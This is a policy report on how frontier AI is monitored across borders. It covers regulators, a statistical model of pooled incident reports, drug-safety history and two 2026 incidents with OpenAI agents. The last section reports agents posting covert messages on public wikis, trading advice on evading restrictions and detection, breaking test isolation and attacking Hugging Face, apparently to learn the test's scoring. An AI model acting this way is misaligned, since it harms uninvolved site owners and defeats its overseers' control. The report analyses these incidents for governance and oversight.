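# Fragmented international monitoring of frontier AI and the limits on sharing information across borders

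## Who watches frontier AI, and how a warning crosses a border

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the agents that developers build on them. Agents are programs that use a model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks, often with internet access. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no numerical threshold. South Korea's AI law and a Chinese standards framework both use about 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the arithmetic done to train a model) as a reference point for systems that deserve extra scrutiny, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from a security-policy institute in Geneva.

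A few companies build frontier AI models, nearly all of them in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) or China (including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot). France has Mistral, but The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* concludes that the EU's AI law will overwhelmingly police companies from outside Europe. National and regional bodies monitor developers, but no international body inspects them.

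The effects of a model are much less tied to a place. A customer in one country can rent a model that runs on servers in a second country and direct an agent at a computer in a third, whose owner may never have dealt with the developer. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run a copy where the developer can't monitor it. A government's authority, however, usually depends on where a company has its offices or sells its products. The EU can set conditions for access to its large market, but a small country whose hospital or bank suffers the damage may be able to do little more than complain.

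The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?* lists cross-border effects and uneven government capacity among the reasons to handle an AI issue internationally, and incident monitoring among the five policy areas where coordination can help most. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect many governments to want incident reports when a model does serious harm within their borders.

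### What counts as a warning, and who holds it

A risk signal is any observation suggesting that a model can do, or has done, something dangerous. It may be a test result, an incident, a near miss, or odd activity that an outsider notices. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or did something its developer or user had not permitted. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An event can be both, as when an agent enters a system without permission and leaves without damaging anything.

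Official definitions tend to be narrower. Qiao and colleagues count an event as an AI incident only if it leads to harm such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, infringed rights or lost property, which would exclude the harmless trespass. California's law uses the term "critical safety incident" for a short list of events, which includes certain kinds of unauthorised access to a model's weights, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

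The earliest signals come from pre-release evaluation, in which testers probe a model for dangerous abilities. The developer and any government institute that took part hold the results. Once a model is running, whether publicly or only for the developer's own use, the developer's logs can show what instructions an agent received and what it did with them. These logs are often the closest thing to a full record of an incident. For an open-weight model, whoever runs the copy holds the logs, if they keep any.

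Victims see the effects of the same event, such as a strange login, an altered file, or a bill for computing time that nobody ordered. Their security staff hold this evidence, and the police or a national cybersecurity agency may hold it too. Users who notice a model misbehaving mostly tell the developer, if they tell anyone. Public traces, such as an agent's forum posts, code it left in an open repository, or a news story, are available to anyone. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that gathers media reports of AI incidents and sorts them automatically. Qiao and colleagues warn that a rise in its records does not necessarily mean that incidents have risen, and that the monitor cannot replace the reporting people need to manage an incident.

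The developer's own staff usually have the most detailed evidence, but the people with the strongest reason to raise an alarm are often elsewhere and have only parts of it.

### The main monitors

The European Commission's AI Office has, on paper, the broadest powers. It supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act and began enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists its main tools: it can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate models itself (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

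The Office soon used these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models.

The Office's obvious weakness is staffing. Shortly before its new powers began, it had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a Commission reply to the European Parliament quoted in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Next Web puts the number at 36 in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. Both figures are far below the minimum of 160 people that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends for supervising general-purpose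 models by 2030, as cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The law also has a gap, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Some of the most important signals arise at that stage.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, mostly by voluntary agreement with developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on evaluations of more than 30 systems.

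Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue on renegotiated terms, and that the arrangements allow the government to evaluate models before release. CAISI had no statute of its own that summer. A bill that would write the centre into law was still at committee stage in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

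CAISI's position had become less secure by November. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, says it had $10 million a year, no permanent head and a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said the government had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The story puts its budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for the British institute.

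A separate American arrangement runs through the intelligence agencies. A June 2026 presidential order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before trusted partners receive them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that participation is voluntary, the benchmarks for hacking ability are classified, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Foreign governments would therefore have had trouble finding out even what the Americans were testing for.

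A 2025 California law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), while the federal government has no compulsory reporting channel. The Cal OES portal also accepts confidential incident reports from the public and periodic summaries of developers' risk assessments, according to the agency's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Only the state's attorney general can penalise a failure to report, by up to $1 million per violation, and from 2027 Cal OES will publish a yearly summary with the details anonymised and aggregated, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Recommendations published on 18 November 2026, which are not yet law, would widen incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety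 framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

China divides the work among several bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has issued rules with other ministries on generative AI services, the labelling of AI-made content, agents and human-like chatbots. TC260, a standards committee, has a framework with a special tier for advanced systems. GCSP says Chinese frameworks require rapid reporting of serious incidents. Research bodies such as the Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance work on evaluation and governance. It is hard to judge from published rules how much of what developers know reaches the regulator.

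| Monitor (late 2026) | Legal power over developers | Size, where known | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (EU) | Can demand documents and model access, seek corrective measures and impose fines | Over 140 staff, about 40 on AI safety | What it requests from providers; complaints and whistleblower reports; little of the testing before release |
| UK AISI | Works mostly by voluntary agreement | Roughly $80 million a year (implied) | Models that developers let it test |
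| CAISI (US) | Works by agreement | $10 million a year | Models that developers let it test, some before release |
| Cal OES (California) | Receives compulsory reports; the attorney general enforces | – | Incident reports, risk summaries, reports from the public |
| Chinese bodies | The internet regulator issues binding rules; the standards committee writes technical frameworks | – | Services offered in China; incidents that developers report |

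Legal power over developers and technical insight into their models mostly belong to different monitors. UK AISI and CAISI have hands-on experience of testing models, but they depend on developers' consent. The AI Office can compel developers to cooperate, but it has far fewer specialists than its task seems to need. The Next Web reports that the Office struggled to get access to some frontier models in the months before August. Several government institutes compare testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, but each monitor is still limited to its own legal reach.

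### Eight steps from noticing to acting

Suppose a customer in Singapore rents a Californian company's model, and an agent running on it breaks into the booking system of a hospital in Brazil. Eight things must happen for a warning to do any good in the United States, where the developer is.

1. Someone notices. This fails if the hospital keeps no record of who logs in to that server.
2. Someone recognises that AI was involved. The hospital's staff may well file the event as an ordinary break-in by a human.
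3. Someone attributes it to a particular model. The traffic may lead back only to a rented cloud server, with nothing to show which model was giving the commands.
4. Someone reports it. The hospital may keep quiet for fear of lawsuits.
5. A foreign authority receives the report. The Brazilian agency may have no agreed contact in Washington or Sacramento, and may end up using a general inbox.
6. That authority understands it. Brazilian and American officials may grade severity on different scales, so that an urgent case looks routine on arrival.
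7. The authority checks it. The decisive evidence is in the developer's logs, and the developer may decline to share them.
8. The authority acts. It may turn out to have no power to order a fix.

A warning has to pass through eight steps in sequence, so modest failure rates compound. If each step worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸). The real rates are unknown, and failures are surely not independent, since a hospital with poor records will also struggle to attribute the attack. The figure only illustrates how a system can lose most of its warnings even when each step usually works.

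When the developer sees the event first, its staff can often recognise and attribute the behaviour quickly because they can read the logs. The harder task is getting them to tell anyone abroad. Even after they do, the information can be hard to interpret. Martino Lena points out that the AI Office has to enforce its rules using definitions that developers partly write themselves, and that developers do not have to report choices such as when to stop testing as decisions. An official who has the complete test report may therefore still not know how thorough the testing was.

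### Three different reasons for silence

When a warning fails to arrive, there are three quite different explanations, and people often run them together.

Sometimes no person or program examines the place where the signal would appear. Examples are the hospital that keeps no login records and a copied open-weight model running on a private machine. Laws on sharing information do not help in these cases because there is no information to share. The remedy is more observation, through better logs, more testers, and somebody whose job is to read incident reports.

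Sometimes someone is watching but lacks access to the information they need. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises press reports that in November 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. The Commission was plainly paying attention by then, but it still needed the companies to supply the basic facts. Legal powers help with this problem, as do technical arrangements for letting outsiders examine a model. However, a power to demand documents is of limited use to an authority that does not know an event took place.

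Sometimes someone knows about a risk but does not pass the information on. The reason may be a duty of confidentiality, national security secrecy, fear for a company's reputation, or the lack of anyone whose job is to tell people abroad. More monitoring would not help in such a case, because whoever knows lacks permission to share, an incentive to share, or a person to call.

When a foreign authority receives no warning, it cannot tell whether nobody detected an incident, investigators lacked access to the evidence, those who knew did not share it, or nothing happened. This makes the three failures hard to measure. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and that cross-border notification and joint exercises lagged behind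 other parts of governance. Their method shows which arrangements exist on paper, but not how many warnings went missing or why. A single event can also involve all three failures, as when a victim never looks, a regulator cannot get the logs, and the developer that has them tells only its own government.

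## How splitting reports among authorities affects detection

An official who receives a warning that has passed through all eight steps may still see only part of the pattern. A single report of an agent deleting the wrong files looks like a user's mistake, but a dozen in a month look like a fault in the model. If those dozen reports go to authorities in several countries, each authority may see only two or three and dismiss them. A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much this hinders detection, and drug regulators have faced the same problem since the 1960s.

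### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that users worldwide report one kind of failure six times a month on average, and that the reports arrive independently of one another. The monthly count then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of random events with a steady average rate. If the average is λ, the chance of at least c reports in a month is

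P(X ≥ c) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, summed over k from 0 to c − 1.

Suppose a new fault doubles the average from 6 reports a month to 12. An authority sees only the monthly count, so it has to choose a number at which to raise the alarm. If a single authority receives every report and raises the alarm at 11 or more, it has a 4.3 percent chance of a false alarm in an ordinary month (λ = 6), or about one every two years. It has a 65 percent chance of catching the fault in its first month (λ = 12).

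If the reports are split evenly among three authorities, each receives two a month in ordinary times and four after the fault appears. An authority that raises the alarm at six reports then has a 21 percent chance of catching the fault in the first month. The chance that at least one of n authorities raises the alarm is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that each one does. For these three authorities, it is 52 percent.

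| Who receives the reports | Alarm at | False alarm somewhere, per ordinary month | A given authority catches the fault in month one | At least one does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One authority | 11 | 4.3% | 65% | 65% |
| Three, even split | 6 | 4.9% | 21% | 52% |
| Six, even split | 5 | 2.2% | 5% | 28% |
| Three, all extra reports go to one | 6 | 4.9% | 81% (the affected one) | 82% |

The row for six authorities slightly overstates how much splitting reports reduces detection, because their threshold is also stricter. A single authority with a similar false-alarm rate (2.0 percent, alarm at 12) would catch the fault 54 percent of the time, still about twice as often as the six authorities.

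Splitting reports among authorities makes an increase harder to detect because random variation is larger relative to a small count. The typical random swing in a Poisson count is the square root of its average. For a single authority, six extra reports are about 2.4 times the typical swing (6/√6). For each of three authorities, two extra reports are 1.4 times the typical swing, and for each of six, one extra report is equal to it.

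Splitting reports among authorities mainly delays detection. After three months, the chance that someone has raised the alarm is 96 percent with one authority, 89 percent with three and 62 percent with six. These figures overstate how well the divided systems work, since an alarm in one country helps the others only if somebody tells them.

### When pooling hides the fault

The last row of the table shows a case where pooling does worse. If all six extra reports go to one of the three authorities, its average rises from two to eight and it catches the fault with probability 81 percent. The pooled authority's probability stays at 65 percent because its total is the same wherever the reports come from. The extra reports are harder to detect in the pooled data because they are added to the whole world's background noise, rather than to the third of it found in the affected country. But the reports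 must be fairly concentrated for the divided system to do better. If four went to one authority and one to each of the others, the divided system would catch the fault 63 percent of the time, about as often as the pooled one.

The same trade-off arises in networks of sensors. In *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks*, Yang, Eckley and Fearnhead (2024) summarise earlier results showing that adding up the evidence from all sensors works best when a change affects most of them, while watching the single highest reading works best when it affects few. A fault in a model's weights is present wherever the model is used, which favours combining reports from all authorities. A fault that appears only in one language, or only when an agent uses one country's payment system, favours having each authority watch its own reports.

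An authority that holds all the reports, labelled by country, can check both the total and each country's count. In the invented example, it could raise the alarm when the total reaches 12 or any one country's count reaches seven. Its false-alarm rate would be at most 3.4 percent, and it would catch the evenly spread fault at least 54 percent of the time and the concentrated one at least 69 percent of the time. The argument against pooling therefore applies only if the authority looks at the total alone.

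The authorities also do not have to share everything. In the method that Yang and colleagues propose, each sensor sends its reading to the centre only when the reading passes a modest local threshold, and the centre adds up what it receives. Suppose that each of the three authorities passes on its monthly count only if the count has reached three, and the centre raises the alarm when the counts it receives reach a total of 10. The false-alarm rate is again 4.3 percent, and the centre catches the evenly spread fault 63 percent of the time, almost as often as with full pooling. Each authority sends nothing in about two-thirds of ordinary months. However, the authorities must be willing to pass on figures that look unremarkable within their own jurisdictions. A rule that lets them share only confirmed dangers would lose most of the benefit of pooling.

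### What the counts leave out

In the model, each report describes a separate event. If each event led to two reports, three events a month would still produce six reports, but the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 11 would double to 8.4 percent. Pooling reports makes this problem worse when a victim, a developer and a newspaper each tell a different authority about the same event.

Adding up reports from different authorities makes sense only if they all count the same thing. If one authority records only completed harm and another includes near misses, the total has no clear meaning. A developer may also release a new version in one country before another, so the same change can appear in their reports at different times. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of the statistical theory, describes a procedure that allows for such delays when it combines data streams,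 which helps most when the signal is weak.

Some evidence can't be assessed by counting reports. A hospital's record of a strange login and a developer's log of an agent's commands are each ambiguous, but together they may identify the culprit. In such cases sharing helps much more than the Poisson model suggests, provided someone compares the two records. Other events, such as an agent copying its own weights to an outside server, are serious enough to act on the first time, without checking whether the month's count is unusual. Drug regulators make the same exception. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has a list of inherently serious events that it prioritises whatever the statistics show.

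### Thalidomide and the pooling of drug reports

Thalidomide was a German sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. It went on sale in the second half of the 1950s, and another 46 countries licensed it, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* gives its names as Contergan in Germany, Distaval in Britain and Australia, and Softenon elsewhere in Europe.

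*Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* dates the first isolated case of a limb malformation after exposure to thalidomide to 1956. About 3,000 cases gradually emerged around the world over the next five years. Doctors in Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium considered heredity, pollution and nuclear tests as possible causes, according to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, a biographical article. In November 1961, the German physician Widukind Lenz linked the malformations to the drug. At about the same time, an Australian doctor, William McBride, wrote to *The Lancet* that malformations, normally seen in about 1.5 percent of babies, had risen to as much as 20 percent among babies whose mothers had taken it (*An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*). By the time the drug left the market in Germany and several other countries, in 1961 and 1962, it had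 harmed some 10,000 children.

These malformations were so rare that even a few cases in one register would have looked alarming. A shared register would probably have led to an earlier warning, provided that it also recorded what the mothers had taken and matched the three names to one drug. This is a judgement, since no such register existed. McBride's discovery supports the other side of the argument, because he noticed a concentrated effect among women who had taken the drug, and that effect would have been much fainter in a count of all births.

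News of the disaster then spread largely by chance. Helen Taussig, an American heart specialist, heard of it from a student in January 1962 and crossed the Atlantic to investigate.

The World Health Assembly responded by calling for the rapid spread of information on adverse drug reactions, which led to a pilot project on international monitoring, as *Pharmacovigilance* recounts. The permanent WHO programme began in 1968 with 10 countries and had 165 by 2019, according to *WHODrug*. National centres collect reports of suspected side effects and send them to a global database, VigiBase, which all members can search. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains the database and regularly screens it for patterns that nobody has thought to look for. *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* explains that reports are pooled because detecting rare reactions requires a very large population.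 The national centres still examine their own reports, so the central screening is an additional check.

### Do pooled reports give an earlier warning?

The clearest test would apply the same method to each country's reports separately and to the pooled reports, then compare the dates of the first alarms. The studies below come close to this test but don't fully match it.

Most of them use disproportionality analysis. Analysts rarely know how many people took a drug, so they can't calculate a rate of harm. Instead, they estimate how many reports would link a drug to an event by chance, by multiplying the number of reports on the drug by the number of reports of the event and dividing by the total number of reports. If the actual number is clearly higher, they flag the pair for human review.

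*Disproportionality Analysis for Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection in Small Databases or Subsets* (2020) tested a method for flagging possible side effects on subsets of VigiBase, including one for each of 131 countries. The researchers shuffled the reports to break the real links between drugs and events, counted the pairs that the method still flagged, and divided by the number flagged in the real data. This ratio was below 0.15 in all 110 countries with enough flagged pairs to assess, and it exceeded 0.10 in only seven. The other 21 countries all had fewer than 500 reports, and 500 became the recommended minimum for a national database. So small national databases don't produce many spurious flags. The study did not measure how many real side effects they miss, but the researchers expected sensitivity to be poor.

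A national database may hold too few reports of a drug–event pair for the pair to be flagged. In *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026) compared Japan's national database with VigiBase and two American databases, excluding reports on COVID-19 vaccines. They flagged a pair only if it had at least five reports. Japan's roughly 890,000 reports covered about 985,000 different pairs, so many pairs had fewer than five reports, and only 9.8 percent were flagged. In VigiBase, which had 34 million reports, 16.1 percent were flagged.

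However, the main American drug database flagged an even higher share, 21.1 percent of pairs, from only 20 million reports. Panajotovikj and Mestres suggest that uneven national reporting habits and duplicates may dilute associations in VigiBase. More than half of all flagged pairs (54.6 percent) appeared in only one of the four databases, including about 307,000 found only in VigiBase and 726,000 found only in the American one. These are statistical flags, not confirmed side effects, so a higher share isn't necessarily better, and the overlap doesn't show which database had a flag first. Candore, Juhlin and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases*, ran 15 algorithms on seven databases and found that performance depended strongly on the threshold and was specific to each database.

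Sandberg, Taavola and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Factor Considerations in Statistical Signal Detection*, searched 15.4 million VigiBase reports for drug-reaction pairs that stood out in one group of patients, such as a country, region or age band, but not in the database as a whole. They assessed 354 of these pairs and judged seven worth telling regulators about. Only one was regional, a possible link between the diabetes drug glibenclamide and palpitations in Asian patients. Pooling can therefore dilute signals, but the researchers could still find these in the pooled database because its reports had kept details such as the patient's country and age.

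PharmTech's *EMA Database Aids Safety Monitoring* reports that statistical screening of the EU-wide database found problems earlier than routine monitoring in about 54 percent of the cases examined. This supports screening a pooled database, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from pooling the reports and how much from the statistical screening.

The painkiller rofecoxib shows the limits of a pool that depends on people filing reports. Its manufacturer withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) reconstructed when the danger became visible in two sources. In VigiBase, which holds reports from more than 100 countries, the link between the drug and heart attacks crossed the alarm threshold only in the last quarter of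 2004, after the withdrawal. In linked health records covering 30 million people in four European countries, it was visible in the third quarter of 2000, when the estimated risk of a heart attack was 4.5 times higher during use of the drug.

The researchers caution that their method did not correct for other differences between patients, and that getting access to the records could have taken another six to twelve months. Both sources were international, so the gap between them reflects the kind of data they held rather than the value of pooling. Doctors had little reason to blame a painkiller for a heart attack, and few reported such cases until the danger was public. About 93 percent of the heart attacks eventually recorded in VigiBase had happened before the withdrawal.

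## Two incidents with OpenAI agents in 2026: who noticed and who was told

In June 2026, the moderator of a small German-language wiki saw a flood of odd edits but had little reason to suspect that they came from a large group of AI agents run by OpenAI. A month later, other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world. Hugging Face raised the alarm within days. OpenAI held the most complete records of both incidents, but somebody else told the public first each time.

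### Messages on a dormant wiki

DseWiki, a site for programmers that anyone can edit, is about 25 years old and had been largely dormant. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises the timeline that outside researchers later pieced together. On 11 May, agents made test edits on a practice page of another wiki, and on 24 May they began posting lists of links on DseWiki. A human moderator noticed the clutter on 2 June and removed it.

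The edits surged on 16 June, reaching about 13,000 over the following week. The moderator was now deleting pages in alphabetical order. On 19 June one agent posted a notice about this, and agents began making backup pages whose names started with ZZZ. Activity stopped on 22 June, except for a final burst of edits on a different topic on 1 and 2 July.

Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that the researchers think OpenAI had given the agents hard research questions and allowed them to search the web for answers, but not to post anything. The agents used DseWiki to pass answers to one another. They also exchanged advice on getting round OpenAI's restrictions and avoiding detection. The known damage to the wiki was slight, and its operator spent some hours cleaning up.

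Most press reports called DseWiki a German website, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*, points out that it is a German-language site based in Graz, Austria. Satter and Seetharaman's reporting supports this. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who provides hosting space and software for DseWiki and five other affected wikis, lives in Austria. The reporters could not reach the wiki's operator, who is a different person, so it is less clear which country the wiki is run from day to day. The country affects which police force or cybersecurity agency the victim would naturally call.

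The counts of posts differ too. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported more than 15,000 edits by agents. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* gives about 18,000 posts, and Cornelißen gives 13,400. The first two figures are compatible because 15,000 is a minimum. Cornelißen's figure is close to the total for the busiest week alone. A fair summary is that agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 posts, most of them in one week.

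### How outsiders found it

Sydney Von Arx, who heads an AI safety nonprofit called Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, found the wiki in late August without a tip-off or access to OpenAI's systems. The Hugging Face attack had made them wonder whether other agents had left traces on the internet, and they searched in several ways. One was to ask Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, what kinds of website an agent might be able to write on, and its list included old wikis.

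The researchers gave their report to Reuters before publishing it on 4 September. OpenAI asked to see it in advance, but both the researchers and Reuters refused. OpenAI therefore first replied that it could not respond meaningfully to findings it had not reviewed. It also said that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face, that it had disclosed relevant incidents, and that it had acted in good faith by working with outside experts.

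OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September. In a statement that Satter reported the same day, the company said that its disclosure practices "need to expand for this new phase of model capabilities" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend. It promised a framework for such reporting.

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, joined the search within hours of the first report. He gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd usernames and repeated phrases. By 9 September, six individuals or groups had shown Reuters evidence of more sites. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian nonprofit, had counted 18 previously unreported sites, and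 Von Arx's group had counted 23. Reuters could not check every claim, but everyone it spoke to put the number of sites above ten.

The sites were scattered and mostly obscure. They included link shorteners run by Vanderbilt University in Tennessee and the University of Toronto, two Polish technology workers' personal sites, and a chemistry wiki set up by a Massachusetts schoolteacher in 2008. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents made close to 30 edits on the chemistry wiki between May and July. The agents also queried an FBI site for public crime statistics, using access keys that others had left exposed. A public Vanderbilt statistics page had recorded those queries, so anyone could read them.

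Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAIs Agenten* that counts of the sites vary because each investigator counts differently and the search was still going on. Axios notes that most finds consist of a handful of posts, much of the material lacks independent confirmation, and nobody had yet traced most of the newer sites to any company. The evidence is much stronger for the core set of sites that several investigators identified by different methods than for the longest list.

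### When OpenAI knew

The statement of 5 September did not say when OpenAI had learned about the wiki, and two kinds of evidence suggest different dates.

The wiki's public server logs show repeated visits from OpenAI employees. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI viewed the site. The researchers thought that staff had probably found out and shut the agents down, which would mean that somebody at the company knew by about 22 June. This inference is reasonable but uncertain. Seetharaman and Satter place the visits after the episode, in which case they can't have led to the shutdown. The agents could also have stopped because their run had ended.

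Two people familiar with the matter gave Seetharaman and Satter a later date. They said OpenAI officials learned of the incident weeks before 4 September and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Both accounts could be true, since an engineer may have stopped the misbehaving run in June without telling executives, who might have heard of it only in July or August.

Four people also told the two reporters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more widely at this kind of activity but had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. That denial does not address what other colleagues did.

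According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the company explained its silence about the wiki by how it classified the event. It treated Hugging Face as a security incident and followed the usual procedure, but regarded the wiki as a case of misalignment similar to others it had already shared. This explanation has some merit, since developers do publish general findings about models that cheat on tests, and an agent that posts answers on a wiki is arguably one more example. However, the effects of such cheating normally stay in the laboratory, and here strangers had to clean them up. A security procedure would ordinarily include contacting the owners of affected systems. Leitner said on 9 September that OpenAI had not been in touch, and the company did not directly answer when asked whether it was contacting site owners.

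### The Hugging Face intrusion

The events behind the July attack also began in May. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents started exchanging messages through an internal software system that month, and there was an outage in early July after agents had compromised that system. Willison dates the first messages to about 8 May. So agents were setting up unauthorised message boards inside OpenAI and on the open web in the same few weeks, and only OpenAI could see both.

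In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. On 7 or 8 July, OpenAI started a large test of its models' hacking abilities, with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents ran on several models, including an internal one. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to take part in the attack, which began on 11 July and wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. The investigators think the attack's main purpose was to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

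Hugging Face detected the intrusion in its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July. Willison reports that OpenAI did not discover the attack, which came from its own test, until 19 July. The public learned on 21 July that OpenAI's models were responsible.

The most likely explanation is the volume of logs at OpenAI, which could not serve as a warning until a person or program read them. The outside investigators later found that even about 1,300 transcripts were too many for three people, and they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Hugging Face had a far smaller problem, because it had to recognise one intruder in systems it was already guarding.

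The disclosure of the attack prompted the search that turned up DseWiki. It also led Anthropic to audit 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, which uncovered unauthorised behaviour by its agents too, according to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*. Other people learned what to look for because one company chose to publish, without any authority having to pass on the information.

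### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. The three wrote the reconstruction above and published it on 26 August. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. The company had planned a two-day visit at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August, partly to give them a more complete set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps.

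OpenAI limited what Wijk and colleagues could examine and publish. It defined the relevant period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation, and its plans to fix the problems. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed them to quote only thirty excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. They state that, except where they say so, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

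Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the exercise to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and investigators have only days to read thousands of pages of logs. He is right about the short time, but the comparison to missing wreckage seems too strong, since the team received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and estimated that its data missed only a small part of the relevant activity.

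David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups such as METR depend on the companies for future access and so have to weigh how hard they can press. This criticism is harder to answer, and Wijk and colleagues more or less concede it in a footnote. They write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

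The limits directly affected what became known about DseWiki. In August, three capable outsiders were at OpenAI's offices, reading about agents that had set up an unauthorised message board. According to the insiders, some OpenAI officials already knew about another board, DseWiki, but the team's remit did not cover earlier incidents from training. Two people with no access found DseWiki by searching the web at about the time the team's report came out.

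### The two chronologies together

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who held the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From about 8 May | Agents exchange messages inside OpenAI's systems | OpenAI, in the United States |
| 24 May | Agents begin posting on DseWiki | Anyone who looked at the site, hosted in Austria; OpenAI's logs |
| 2 June | The moderator removes the posts | The moderator, who had no access to OpenAI's logs |
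| 16–22 June | About 13,000 edits, then an abrupt stop | The same; possibly OpenAI staff who visited the wiki |
| 8–13 July | Agents plan and carry out the attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face saw the intrusion; OpenAI's logs showed its origin |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public knew of an attack, but not whose agents were behind it |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI discovers the source, and the public learns of it | OpenAI; the public had an outline |
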